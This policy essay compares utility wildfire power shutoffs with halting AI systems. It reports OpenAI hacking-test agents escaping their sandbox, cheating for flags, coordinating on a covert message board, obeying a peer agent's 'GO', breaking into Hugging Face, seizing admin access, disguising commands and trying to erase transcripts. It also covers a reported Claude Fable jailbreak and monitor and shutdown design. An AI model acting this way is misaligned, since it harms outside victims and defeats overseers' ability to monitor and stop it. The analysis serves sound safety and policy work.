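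The CPUC fined PG&E $106 million for how it handled the shutoffs, mostly for failing to notify customers properly. The company's website had failed, its outage maps were wrong, and about 50,000 customers got no advance notice, including roughly 1,100 in a programme for people with medical needs. In a separate decision, the CPUC found that PG&E had not identified the safety risks of cutting the power, and so could not have weighed them properly. This time the CPUC was reluctant to impose a fine because it also wanted utilities to carry out necessary shutoffs, so it adjusted what the company could charge for electricity instead. *CPUC faults utilities for failing to protect public safety* (Larson, 2021) reports that the state's two other large investor-owned utilities had also broken the guidelines in many of their 2019 shutoffs.

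### The night PacifiCorp left the power on

On September 7, 2020, hours before a windstorm, the Oregon governor's chief of staff, Nik Blosser, arranged a call with several utilities, including PacifiCorp. Doug Grafe, the state's chief of fire protection, warned them that power lines would start more fires. But the state had no authority to order a shutoff, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon officials wanted utilities to shut down power lines before 2020 wildfires* (2023).

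Blosser later testified that he never explicitly asked the companies to cut the power, because he believed he lacked the authority. "We could not explicitly order them to shut the power off," he said, according to KGW, so the officials tried to get the same result by other means. ETRANS may have asked Italy for too little in 2003 for a similar reason, but in Oregon's case testimony supports that explanation. The officials could have explicitly asked for a shutoff without having the authority to order one.

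Portland General Electric, the other large utility in Oregon, cut power around Mount Hood, but PacifiCorp kept its lines live. That night the fire chief of Mill City, Leland Ohrt, found a line throwing sparks into dry vegetation and sprayed it with water until it exploded and went dead. Haas (2023) reports in *As 2020 wildfire trial defense begins, PacifiCorp offers competing experts to jury* that Ohrt also had his dispatcher ask PacifiCorp to shut off the power, but it stayed on. Ohrt nevertheless testified for the company, blaming the US Forest Service for letting a nearby fire started by lightning smoulder for weeks.

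PacifiCorp argued that shutoffs were unheard of in Oregon at the time and that it had to balance the risk of fire against the danger of cutting power across a wide area. It also said that electricity helped first responders and evacuees. These considerations are reasonable, and California requires utilities to weigh much the same ones. But Portland General's decision to shut off power weakens the first argument. Even if leaving the lines live was reasonable that afternoon, it was harder to defend once lines had fallen and fires had started.

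The plaintiffs also accused PacifiCorp of withholding three records related to the call, including a voicemail. OPB (2023) reported that the company said the records had probably never existed, and that the judge declined to punish it.

### The verdict and the appeals

In June 2023 a jury found PacifiCorp liable for negligence, gross negligence, nuisance and trespass over four fires. It awarded 17 plaintiffs nearly $72 million in compensation and nearly $18 million in punitive damages, according to Sickinger. Later juries set damages for other class members, and the awards reached $1.25 billion for 201 plaintiffs.

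The verdict does not show that leaving the power on was enough to make PacifiCorp liable. In *James v. PacifiCorp* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals lists ten failures that the plaintiffs alleged for each fire. Three were failures to switch off lines, one during dangerous weather, one after some lines had fallen, and one after fires had begun. Others concerned uncleared vegetation, poor inspections and inadequate weather information. The jurors had to decide whether PacifiCorp's conduct as a whole was wrongful, so nobody can tell which allegations persuaded them.

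On April 8, 2026, the appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had instructed the jury, "You may assume that the evidence at the trial applies to all ..." The class included the owners of more than 2,000 properties, some of them over a hundred miles apart. Evidence about how one fire started did not necessarily support the claim of someone whose house had burned in another. In the largest area, Santiam Canyon, the plaintiffs blamed PacifiCorp partly for fires its equipment had started and partly for driving out the crews who might have stopped the lightning fire. The court did not decide whether PacifiCorp should have cut the power.

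The Oregon Supreme Court heard the case on November 3, 2026. Many of the justices seemed to doubt that the sentence had confused the jury, which had filled out separate verdict forms for each fire, according to OPB's *Wildfire survivors pack courtroom for PacifiCorp lawsuit* (2026). On November 20 the court widened its review to all the errors PacifiCorp alleges, which may include the decision to allow a class action. Briefs are due in early 2027, and there will be no more damages trials while the appeal continues, according to Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility Lauds Oregon High Court's Expanded Review of Wildfire Suit* (2026).

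Stempel (2026), in *Berkshire-owned utility's wildfire lawsuits head to Oregon Supreme Court*, reports that by June 30 PacifiCorp had paid or agreed to pay about $2.3 billion to people outside the class, and another $575 million to the US government over six fires in Oregon and California. Together, these amounts are more than half of the $5.1 billion that Berkshire paid for the company in 2006. If the plaintiffs win, PacifiCorp could owe tens of billions more.

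### When only one kind of mistake is expensive

Suppose leaving a line live through a storm has a probability *p* of starting a fire that would cost *L*, and a shutoff would cost *C* and remove the risk. The expected cost of leaving the line live is *p* × *L*, so shutting it off is better when *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, which means *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If a fire would cost $1 billion and a shutoff $20 million, the utility should shut off the line whenever the chance of a fire is above 2%.

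Those figures include the costs to everyone, but a utility may compare only the costs it expects to pay itself. If it pays a share *f* of the fire's cost and a share *s* of the shutoff's cost, its threshold becomes (*s* × *C*)/(*f* × *L*).

| What the utility pays | It switches off above | When the chance of fire is 0.5% | When the chance of fire is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of both costs | 2% | Leaves the line live | Switches off |
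| All of the fire, 5% of the shutoff | 0.1% | Switches off, at an expected net cost to everyone of $15 million | Switches off |
| 5% of the fire, all of the shutoff | 40% | Leaves the line live | Leaves it live, at an expected net cost to everyone of $80 million |
| 5% of both costs | 2% | Leaves the line live | Switches off |

A California utility that follows the rules is probably closest to the second row. It can owe enormous sums for a fire, while *Gantner* protects it from at least some claims over a shutoff. The CPUC's fine restores part of the shutoff cost that the utility would otherwise avoid. The fine was about 4% of what Gantner had asked for, though no court tested his figure. It mainly punished poor notice, so a utility that gave proper warning before an unnecessary shutoff might pay much less.

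In the last row, the utility makes the right choice even though it pays very little, because it pays the same share of each cost. But it has little reason to spend on better forecasts or clearing trees. Complete immunity, such as ERCOT's, reduces both shares to almost nothing, so the decision is guided mainly by professional duty and regulation.

Negligence law should in principle correct the second row. If the chance of a fire was only 0.5%, leaving the line live was reasonable, and the utility should owe nothing even if a fire started. But jurors hear only about the days when there was a fire, and they may find it hard to believe that the chance had looked so low. The lightning fire in Oregon would also have burned whether or not PacifiCorp cut the power, so *p* should be how much a shutoff lowers the risk of fire, which may be less than the whole risk.

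### A deployer with a 3% suspicion

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to book trucks and pay drivers. A security program reports that the agent has opened a client's personnel files, which it has never needed before. It may be checking an invoice, or somebody may have tricked it into stealing data. The manager on duty thinks there is a 3% chance of a serious breach, which would cost $4 million in total. Halting the agent for the day would cost $50,000 in missed bookings. The threshold for halting is $50,000 divided by $4 million, or 1.25%, so she should halt it.

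But much of the $4 million would fall on the client and its employees. If the freight company expects to pay only $1 million, its own threshold is 5%, and the manager has a financial reason to leave the agent running. Many deployers are probably closer to this position, the third row of the table, than to PG&E's, because they bear most of the cost of a halt and only part of the harm to outsiders. This conflict doesn't arise when an agent threatens only the deployer's own files.

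One remedy is to make the deployer pay for more of the harm, and another is to make stopping cheaper. PG&E has been adding switches that let it cut power to smaller groups of customers, according to its *PSPS Pre-Season Report* (2025). The freight company could similarly block the agent's access to client files while letting it continue to book trucks. If that costs $5,000, the company's own threshold falls to 0.5%, and the manager has a good reason to act even though the company would still pay only a quarter of the loss.

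The 3% in this calculation is a guess. PG&E's models draw on decades of weather data, while a deployer has few past incidents to compare. If the true chance could be anywhere between 0.5% and 10%, a full halt may or may not be justified. Curtailing the agent by blocking its access to the files is cheap and worthwhile across the whole range, since even a 0.5% chance of losing $4 million is an expected loss of $20,000.

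A liability shield would not make up for the missed bookings, and legislation called the AI Kill Switch Act includes none.

California's restart procedure applies fairly well to AI agents. A lack of new alerts does not show that an agent is safe to restart, just as a drop in the wind does not show that power lines are safe to re-energize. Before restoring access, someone should check which credentials the agent used, what accounts it opened and what tasks it scheduled, using records the agent could not alter. The company will want to hurry because it loses bookings every hour. It can shorten the wait by having people and tools ready for the inspection, as PG&E does with its patrols.

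### Can stopping be too cheap?

The main objection to letting the decision maker pay little for shutoffs is that it will use them too often. Suppose a season has 20 windy days, each with a 0.5% chance of a fire. The utility in the second row of the table would shut off power on all 20, at a total cost of $400 million, to avoid fires with an expected cost of $100 million. It might also put off repairs, since shutoffs would protect it from fires largely at its customers' expense. Gantner alleged something similar.

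The evidence that California's utilities cut power too often is limited. The CPUC found that PG&E had failed to consider the dangers of its 2019 shutoffs, which makes overuse more likely but does not show how many of the shutoffs were unnecessary. Gantner alleged that gusts during one shutoff never came close to 92 miles an hour, which he called the CPUC's threshold, but the CPUC said it had declined to make wind speed the deciding factor.

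AI companies could make the same mistake. A developer that can easily halt an agent might release it with less testing and leave its customers to cope with the interruptions. Staff who halt agents at every alert may also drive colleagues to tools that nobody monitors.

A high number of false alarms does not prove overuse, though. If the freight company halted its agent 100 times, each time with a 3% chance of a breach, about 97 of the halts would be false alarms. Halting would still be worthwhile, because the 100 halts would cost $5 million and prevent about $12 million in losses. The company would be halting too often if fewer than about one halt in 80 prevented a breach. To find out, it would have to inspect the agent after every halt, including those that looked like false alarms.

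## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not know for more than a week. The agents had escaped from a hacking test on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could have halted them, since it ran both the models and the test, but it did not realise it needed to. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but could only shut the agents out of its own systems, because it did not know who was running them.

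Most of the evidence about how people responded comes from OpenAI, which published a statement on July 21 and a technical report on August 26. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as the technical report. Two METR staff members and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they covered and could remove confidential information, and the investigation's scope did not include OpenAI's own response. The findings are good evidence of what the agents did but cannot confirm OpenAI's account of who noticed what.

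### A test that some agents could not pass

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent is supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and attack one assigned program. It proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test without the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

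OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. Stuck agents looked for other ways to pass. They escaped by exploiting flaws in the internal service they used to get software packages. They also turned that service into a message board, where about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the unsolved 198.

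OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR found that they were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. Many had already obtained their flags by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

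The agents also gave one another orders. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because attacking Hugging Face seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first one resumed, writing "GO authorization arrived!" Some agents refused to take part, and others ignored requests to pause. Accepting permission from a stranger is dangerous for much the same reason as shutting down for one, as the agent in Perez's example did.

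### Eight weeks of warnings

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left the first request for help on the package service | Apparently nobody noticed |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw this and some of the messages |
| June 27 | Scanned OpenAI's research network | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised against stopping the run |
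| July 4–5 | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and took the service offline |
| July 7–8 | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI had just resumed its hacking tests |
| July 11 | Ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| July 13 | Lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off |
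| July 19 | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert and began stopping the test |
| July 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

FirstEnergy's alarms failed in 2003, but OpenAI's alarms worked on June 27 and again on July 5. The June responders found the message board and identified the test that the agents came from. OpenAI says on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff "determined" this. If they only advised, someone else presumably made the decision, and OpenAI's report does not identify that person.

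The report gives no reason for the advice either. Perhaps the staff found the alarm hard to interpret because agents are supposed to hack in a hacking test. But each agent had an assigned target, and OpenAI's research network was not one of them. A trigger based on where an agent was working, instead of how suspicious its actions looked, would have been easier to interpret.

A test is also one of the least disruptive things a developer can halt. Nobody depended on the ExploitGym agents for work such as ordering a pharmacy's insulin, and OpenAI could have run the test again later. By the reasoning in the wildfire cases, a small chance of serious harm should have been enough to justify stopping. But the delay would have hurt only OpenAI, while much of the harm from an escape would fall on others.

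Stopping that run might not have saved Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it belonged to later runs. The restart on July 7 probably mattered more. After the package service failed, the responders revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and rebuilt the service, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8.

The leaders handling the July failure did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen agents using it in May and the on-call responders had found it in June. They repaired what the agents had broken without learning that the agents were cooperating. FirstEnergy's computer staff had made a similar mistake when they restarted a server and did not ask the control room whether the alarms had come back.

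Repairing the service could not fix the whole problem, because part of it was in the model. The main model in the attack had been in training while the first message board existed. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded unauthorised communication and attempts to get around the limits of the test environment. Rebuilding the service erased the old messages, but agents running on that model soon found another way to leave new ones. PG&E's crews inspect a power line before they switch it back on. An equivalent inspection before July 7 would have had to cover the agents' reasoning and training as well as the damaged service.

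### Hugging Face shuts the agents out

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's detection system found the intrusion by using a language model to sort through security alerts. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to the police and other authorities. On July 16 the company announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it and said it did not know which model was involved.

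Hugging Face did not need to know who was behind the intrusion to protect itself, because revoking a password works no matter who is using it. But this halted the agents only on Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI's tests were still running, and between July 13 and July 19 agents took over more of OpenAI's internal systems. If they had attacked a second outside company, its staff would have had to discover and stop the intrusion from scratch.

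The July 13 cut-off may also have been less decisive than it looks. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack that it could identify, stopped running around the start of July 12. It does not know why. If they had reached a limit on how long they could run, a routine setting stopped them before the emergency cut-off.

When Hugging Face sent records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safeguards against attackers blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company switched to an openly available model on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security teams, though such access is far more useful if a company has it before an attack.

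On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its own connection to the intrusion on July 20, when responders investigating the July 19 alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, but it is unclear when anyone at Hugging Face recognised the name.

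Tracing the agents took nine days from their first commands on Hugging Face's servers and four days from the public announcement. The second period might have been shorter if there had been a rule that, whenever a company reports an attack by unidentified agents, developers testing agents' hacking abilities search their own network records for contact with the victim. The search should not depend on suspicion, because OpenAI had no particular reason to suspect itself on July 16.

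### Ten days to stop everything

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of internal accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of the machine hosting one of the sandboxes and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI does not report that agents used these to interfere with the tool, but an agent that can read such credentials might be able to suppress the alerts its activity triggers.

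After stopping the runs, OpenAI had fully blocked new runs of the test by July 20, and by July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. They then found another version of the model in occasional use and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert. OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to cooperate in these steps. A developer would presumably need longer to halt a model it had licensed to other firms.

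Halting the original agents would not have removed everything they left behind. Some of the agents active on July 19 ran on a different model, and they used keys and code they found from the earlier activity to regain administrator control. An order to halt an agent should therefore include finding and removing anything later agents could use.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

OpenAI's main change is to extend its monitoring of the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before and between actions. Its monitors had already covered many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the ExploitGym runs in the incident. OpenAI now requires them for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for evaluations whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was the less active of the two models in the attack.

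The most severe alerts page researchers and security engineers at any hour, and these responders are allowed to end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 test, which predated this rule, kept running because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

This rule would have made a large difference on July 19. If the alert had paged someone immediately and they had used the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule would have helped less on July 11. Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and posted stolen credentials on their message board 26 minutes later. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so with another 30 minutes to decide, a pause might have come as late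 as 05:38. That would have been too late to keep the credentials from spreading, but more than ten hours before the agents ran their first command at Hugging Face.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from this incident, so their designers already knew what behaviour to detect, and the next incident may look different.

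The rules are clearer about stopping an experiment than about restarting one. Responders on duty may stop an experiment, but OpenAI's technical report lists "approving restoration" among the decisions for which OpenAI still had to settle who has authority. After what happened on July 7, the gap on restarting seems the more important one. The person who approves a restart should ideally not be the person whose research is on hold. The approver should also have to record what the agents did, why, and what has changed since.

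OpenAI has also halted some much more expensive work. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of the incident and partly because an upcoming model might be exceptionally good at hacking. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wanted more evidence of the models' behaviour before going ahead, which is a better condition for restarting than a set date.

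### When the monitor pulls the switch

OpenAI eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with milder responses for less serious problems. It is also working on a system that would end a test if the people it paged did not respond soon enough. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring that come before the human response, including probes of a model's internal activity, a second model that reviews its behaviour, and an agent that investigates.

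The argument for automatic shutdown, as for automatic load shedding, is that people may respond too slowly. But a relay measures a physical quantity with a known connection to the danger, while a monitor of AI agents has to determine whether a long series of actions is harmful, partly from text the agents themselves produce. Even a relay can do harm if it measures the wrong thing, as in Spain in 2025.

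False alarms could be common even with a good monitor, because dangerous runs are rare. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests a day, of which ten are dangerous. The monitor catches nine of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 100, so only nine of the 109 alarms are real. Spending the full 30 minutes on each alarm would take almost 55 hours a day, the work of about seven people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewers might well start dismissing alarms without looking closely. Automatic shutdown could therefore be safer than human review, even though it makes more unnecessary stops.

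Whether 100 unnecessary stops a day are tolerable depends on what the agents are doing. If repeating a test costs $500, the false alarms cost $50,000 a day, which a large developer might reasonably accept to prevent a break-in. The same error rate among agents that order medicines would be much harder to justify. OpenAI is therefore sensible to start with research and testing, where few outsiders depend on an agent being available. For customers' agents, the monitor could first cut off one tool or make an account read-only, and leave full halts to people except in extreme danger.

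The agents' ability to alter records is a harder problem. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had made a tool appear to run one command while it ran another. These were small trials. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors use different records from the ones METR received. METR did not see the agents trying to falsify their chain of thought, which is encouraging for the kind of monitoring OpenAI has chosen. But if developers trained models on what the monitors flagged, the models might learn to leave it out of their reasoning. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought.

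An automatic shutdown also has to preserve the evidence. Some agents tried to make their sandboxes reset because a reset would have erased recent activity from their transcripts. METR saw no sign that they succeeded by July 13. If a shutdown cleared the sandbox, an agent could hide its actions by setting off the alarm. Freezing the sandbox and copying its contents elsewhere would prevent this. It would also make a false alarm less disruptive, since the developer could resume the test where it had stopped.

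### Who answers for the missed warnings

OpenAI has accepted part of the blame for missing the early warnings. It wrote in its technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a shorter account published the same day that they "should have".

The July 7 restart looks hardest to explain, because OpenAI resumed the tests within two days of learning that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. Neither document says who approved the restart.

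OpenAI can argue that these warnings look clearer in hindsight. Trying to bypass a control is common in a hacking test, the flaws that let the agents out in July were previously unknown, and OpenAI has called the incident the first known case of its kind. This argument defends OpenAI's conduct in May better than its conduct in July, because even without knowing the exact flaw, a company can foresee that agents trained to find flaws might find another.

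Written triggers for escalation would leave less to argue about. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised cooperation between separate runs. Its agents had done both by late May, more than six weeks before they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Under such a rule, the team that saw this would have had to report it, even if it did not look serious. Staff also need a quick way to act on a trigger. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by agent, type of work or task. In July, ten days after the alert, its staff were still finding versions of the model to shut down.

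Much of what outsiders know about the missed warnings comes from documents that OpenAI chose to publish. If critics use those documents mainly to blame OpenAI, other developers may publish less. METR had a similar concern, and acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A legal duty to report serious incidents would reduce this problem, because developers could no longer protect themselves by staying silent.

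## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI took ten days to shut down every version of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. A month earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most powerful models within hours. Officials feared that people would misuse the models for hacking, though no agent was out of control at the time. They used export controls, the rules on what technology American companies may send abroad or give to foreigners.

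### Three days from release to withdrawal

On June 9 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for danger. Perez explains that these classifiers diverted requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

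Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past such safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Early on Friday, June 12, officials spoke with Anthropic for hours but could not persuade it to withdraw the public model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 13:00 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without explaining the threat.

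Anthropic had no written order when it received that deadline. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 17:21, after the 90 minutes had passed. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick gave no reason and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Fable's users had lost access by about 22:00.

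### An order about foreigners that stopped everyone

The letter did not bar American citizens and permanent residents from using the models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. If, for example, Fable had 100 million foreign users and a quick check caught 99.9% of them, 100,000 people would still be using the model unlawfully. A company facing criminal penalties would be unlikely to take that risk on a Friday evening.

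It is unclear whether the Commerce Department intended this wider effect, but it may have suited the government, which had asked for a full withdrawal that same afternoon. If so, an order about foreigners achieved something officials may have had no power to order for Americans. Oregon officials had a similar gap in their authority in 2020 and tried to get around it by hinting.

The order's breadth caused additional harm. It covered Mythos 5, although the reported jailbreak was of Fable 5, so organisations that used Mythos to find and repair flaws lost it too. Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The government lifted the order a week later, but some customers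 abroad had already begun to doubt they could rely on American models. Lawfare reports that a Japanese developer advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls."

A narrower stop had worked shortly before. Officials had considered export controls because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. Both sides knew which customer was at issue. Anthropic revoked that company's access and the administration held off, according to Duncan (2026) in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*.

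Lutnick took a similar approach in a second letter on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he let organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Although Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it could easily check whether a customer was on the list.

A developer could prepare for such orders by recording what each business customer's agents do and which tools they use. It could then cut off every agent that scans software for flaws without stopping those that book trucks. Checking the nationality of each person who uses a model would be slower and more intrusive.

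### What export law can reach

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, although Perez describes the directive as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence. Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but he restricted users from every foreign country. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

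Whether these powers cover the order depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

| Possible export | Whom a control would affect | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, the numbers that make up the model | Foreign employees who work with them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
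| Dangerous answers, such as code for a cyberattack | Foreign users who ask for them | Lutnick restricted the whole model, not particular answers |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Export rules have traditionally not covered software that people use remotely |

To justify cutting off all foreign users, the Commerce Department probably needs the broadest reading, in which any use counts as an export. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But somebody who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the source code, and the department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it.

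The government's best reply may be that a rival could distill the model, by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law already covered it. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, still thought the legal framework was plausible on its face.

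Even a valid order of this kind controls only who may receive technology. If Lutnick had sent OpenAI the same letter during the attack on Hugging Face, American staff could lawfully have kept running the test that the agents came from. The letter also would not have stopped any copies running abroad.

The June order provides little evidence of how well a government could stop an escaped agent, because Anthropic knew where its models were running, controlled access to them and complied. Agents built on Fable lost the model they depended on, but nobody had to find an agent that held secret credentials or was trying to stay active.

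### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an order on advanced AI, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section on this framework states that it does not authorise mandatory preclearance, a requirement to get government approval before a release. But this limit applies only to that section, and a later clause leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact. The order therefore neither authorised the letter nor ruled it out.

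Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). It is hard to see how Anthropic could have followed a framework that agencies had until August 1 to design. The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and heard no objection. Lawfare cites an official's claim that the administration had tried to delay the release.

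The letter made the framework less voluntary in practice. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the framework. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June at the government's request, and Perez writes that it complied under protest. Such an informal request is even harder to review than Lutnick's letter because there is no order to challenge in court.

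### How serious was the jailbreak?

The most detailed public defence of the order came from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could help someone get a cyber weapon working, and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks called the order a reluctant step and wanted it lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

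Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, gave a much milder account, in which the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find. The statement did not mention that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on June 30. Every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

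Those tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had a great deal to lose. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company. She read it and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Amazon risked harming a company it had invested in, which suggests that its concern was sincere but does not show that the flaw was serious.

Some of the disagreement may come from how Anthropic set its classifiers, which blocked many requests that were probably harmless in order to leave a margin of safety. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's researchers had bypassed the classifiers without coming close to anything dangerous. Officials may have worried more about the bypass itself, since the classifiers were there to keep the public from using Mythos's abilities. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. If so, learning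 that weaker models could produce the same results as the researchers got would not have reassured officials.

The important question is therefore whether somebody could have extended the technique to more dangerous tasks. Anthropic reported that no tester had found a jailbreak that broadly unlocked Fable's hacking abilities. The public evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic, favours the company on this point.

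Officials may also have had other reasons for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a fear that a Chinese organisation had obtained Mythos, which would help explain why the order covered Mythos and applied to foreigners. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated. Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, so outsiders could not check that claim.

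### Speed, secrecy and the people who had to fix the flaw

If the government's fears were right, it had good reason to hurry. Each hour the models stayed online would have given attackers more time, and attackers could have learned what to try from a public explanation. An ordinary rule requires public notice and comment, which would have taken far too long. Kessler testified that, unlike licence decisions, letters of this kind do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

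A developer may also be too confident in its own product, and it loses money by withdrawing it. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator Zvi concludes that there was no jailbreak. He still thinks that the White House needs the power to take such a model offline when it has a good reason, that it deserves some deference in an emergency, and that Anthropic should have taken Fable down.

These arguments justify keeping the details from attackers, but Anthropic's staff needed those details to fix the flaw. The company reported on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The letter also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, and Rozenshtein warned that these employees might include researchers needed for the repair. The department did not exempt them until June 26, and only for Mythos 5.

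A grid coordinator does not have to justify an instruction, but she does specify how much to cut, where and by when. Lutnick could have described the technique in a confidential annex and exempted anyone working on the repair. He could also have made the order expire after a week unless he renewed it and gave reasons. Instead, the order applied "until further notice", so the department had no deadline for reconsidering it.

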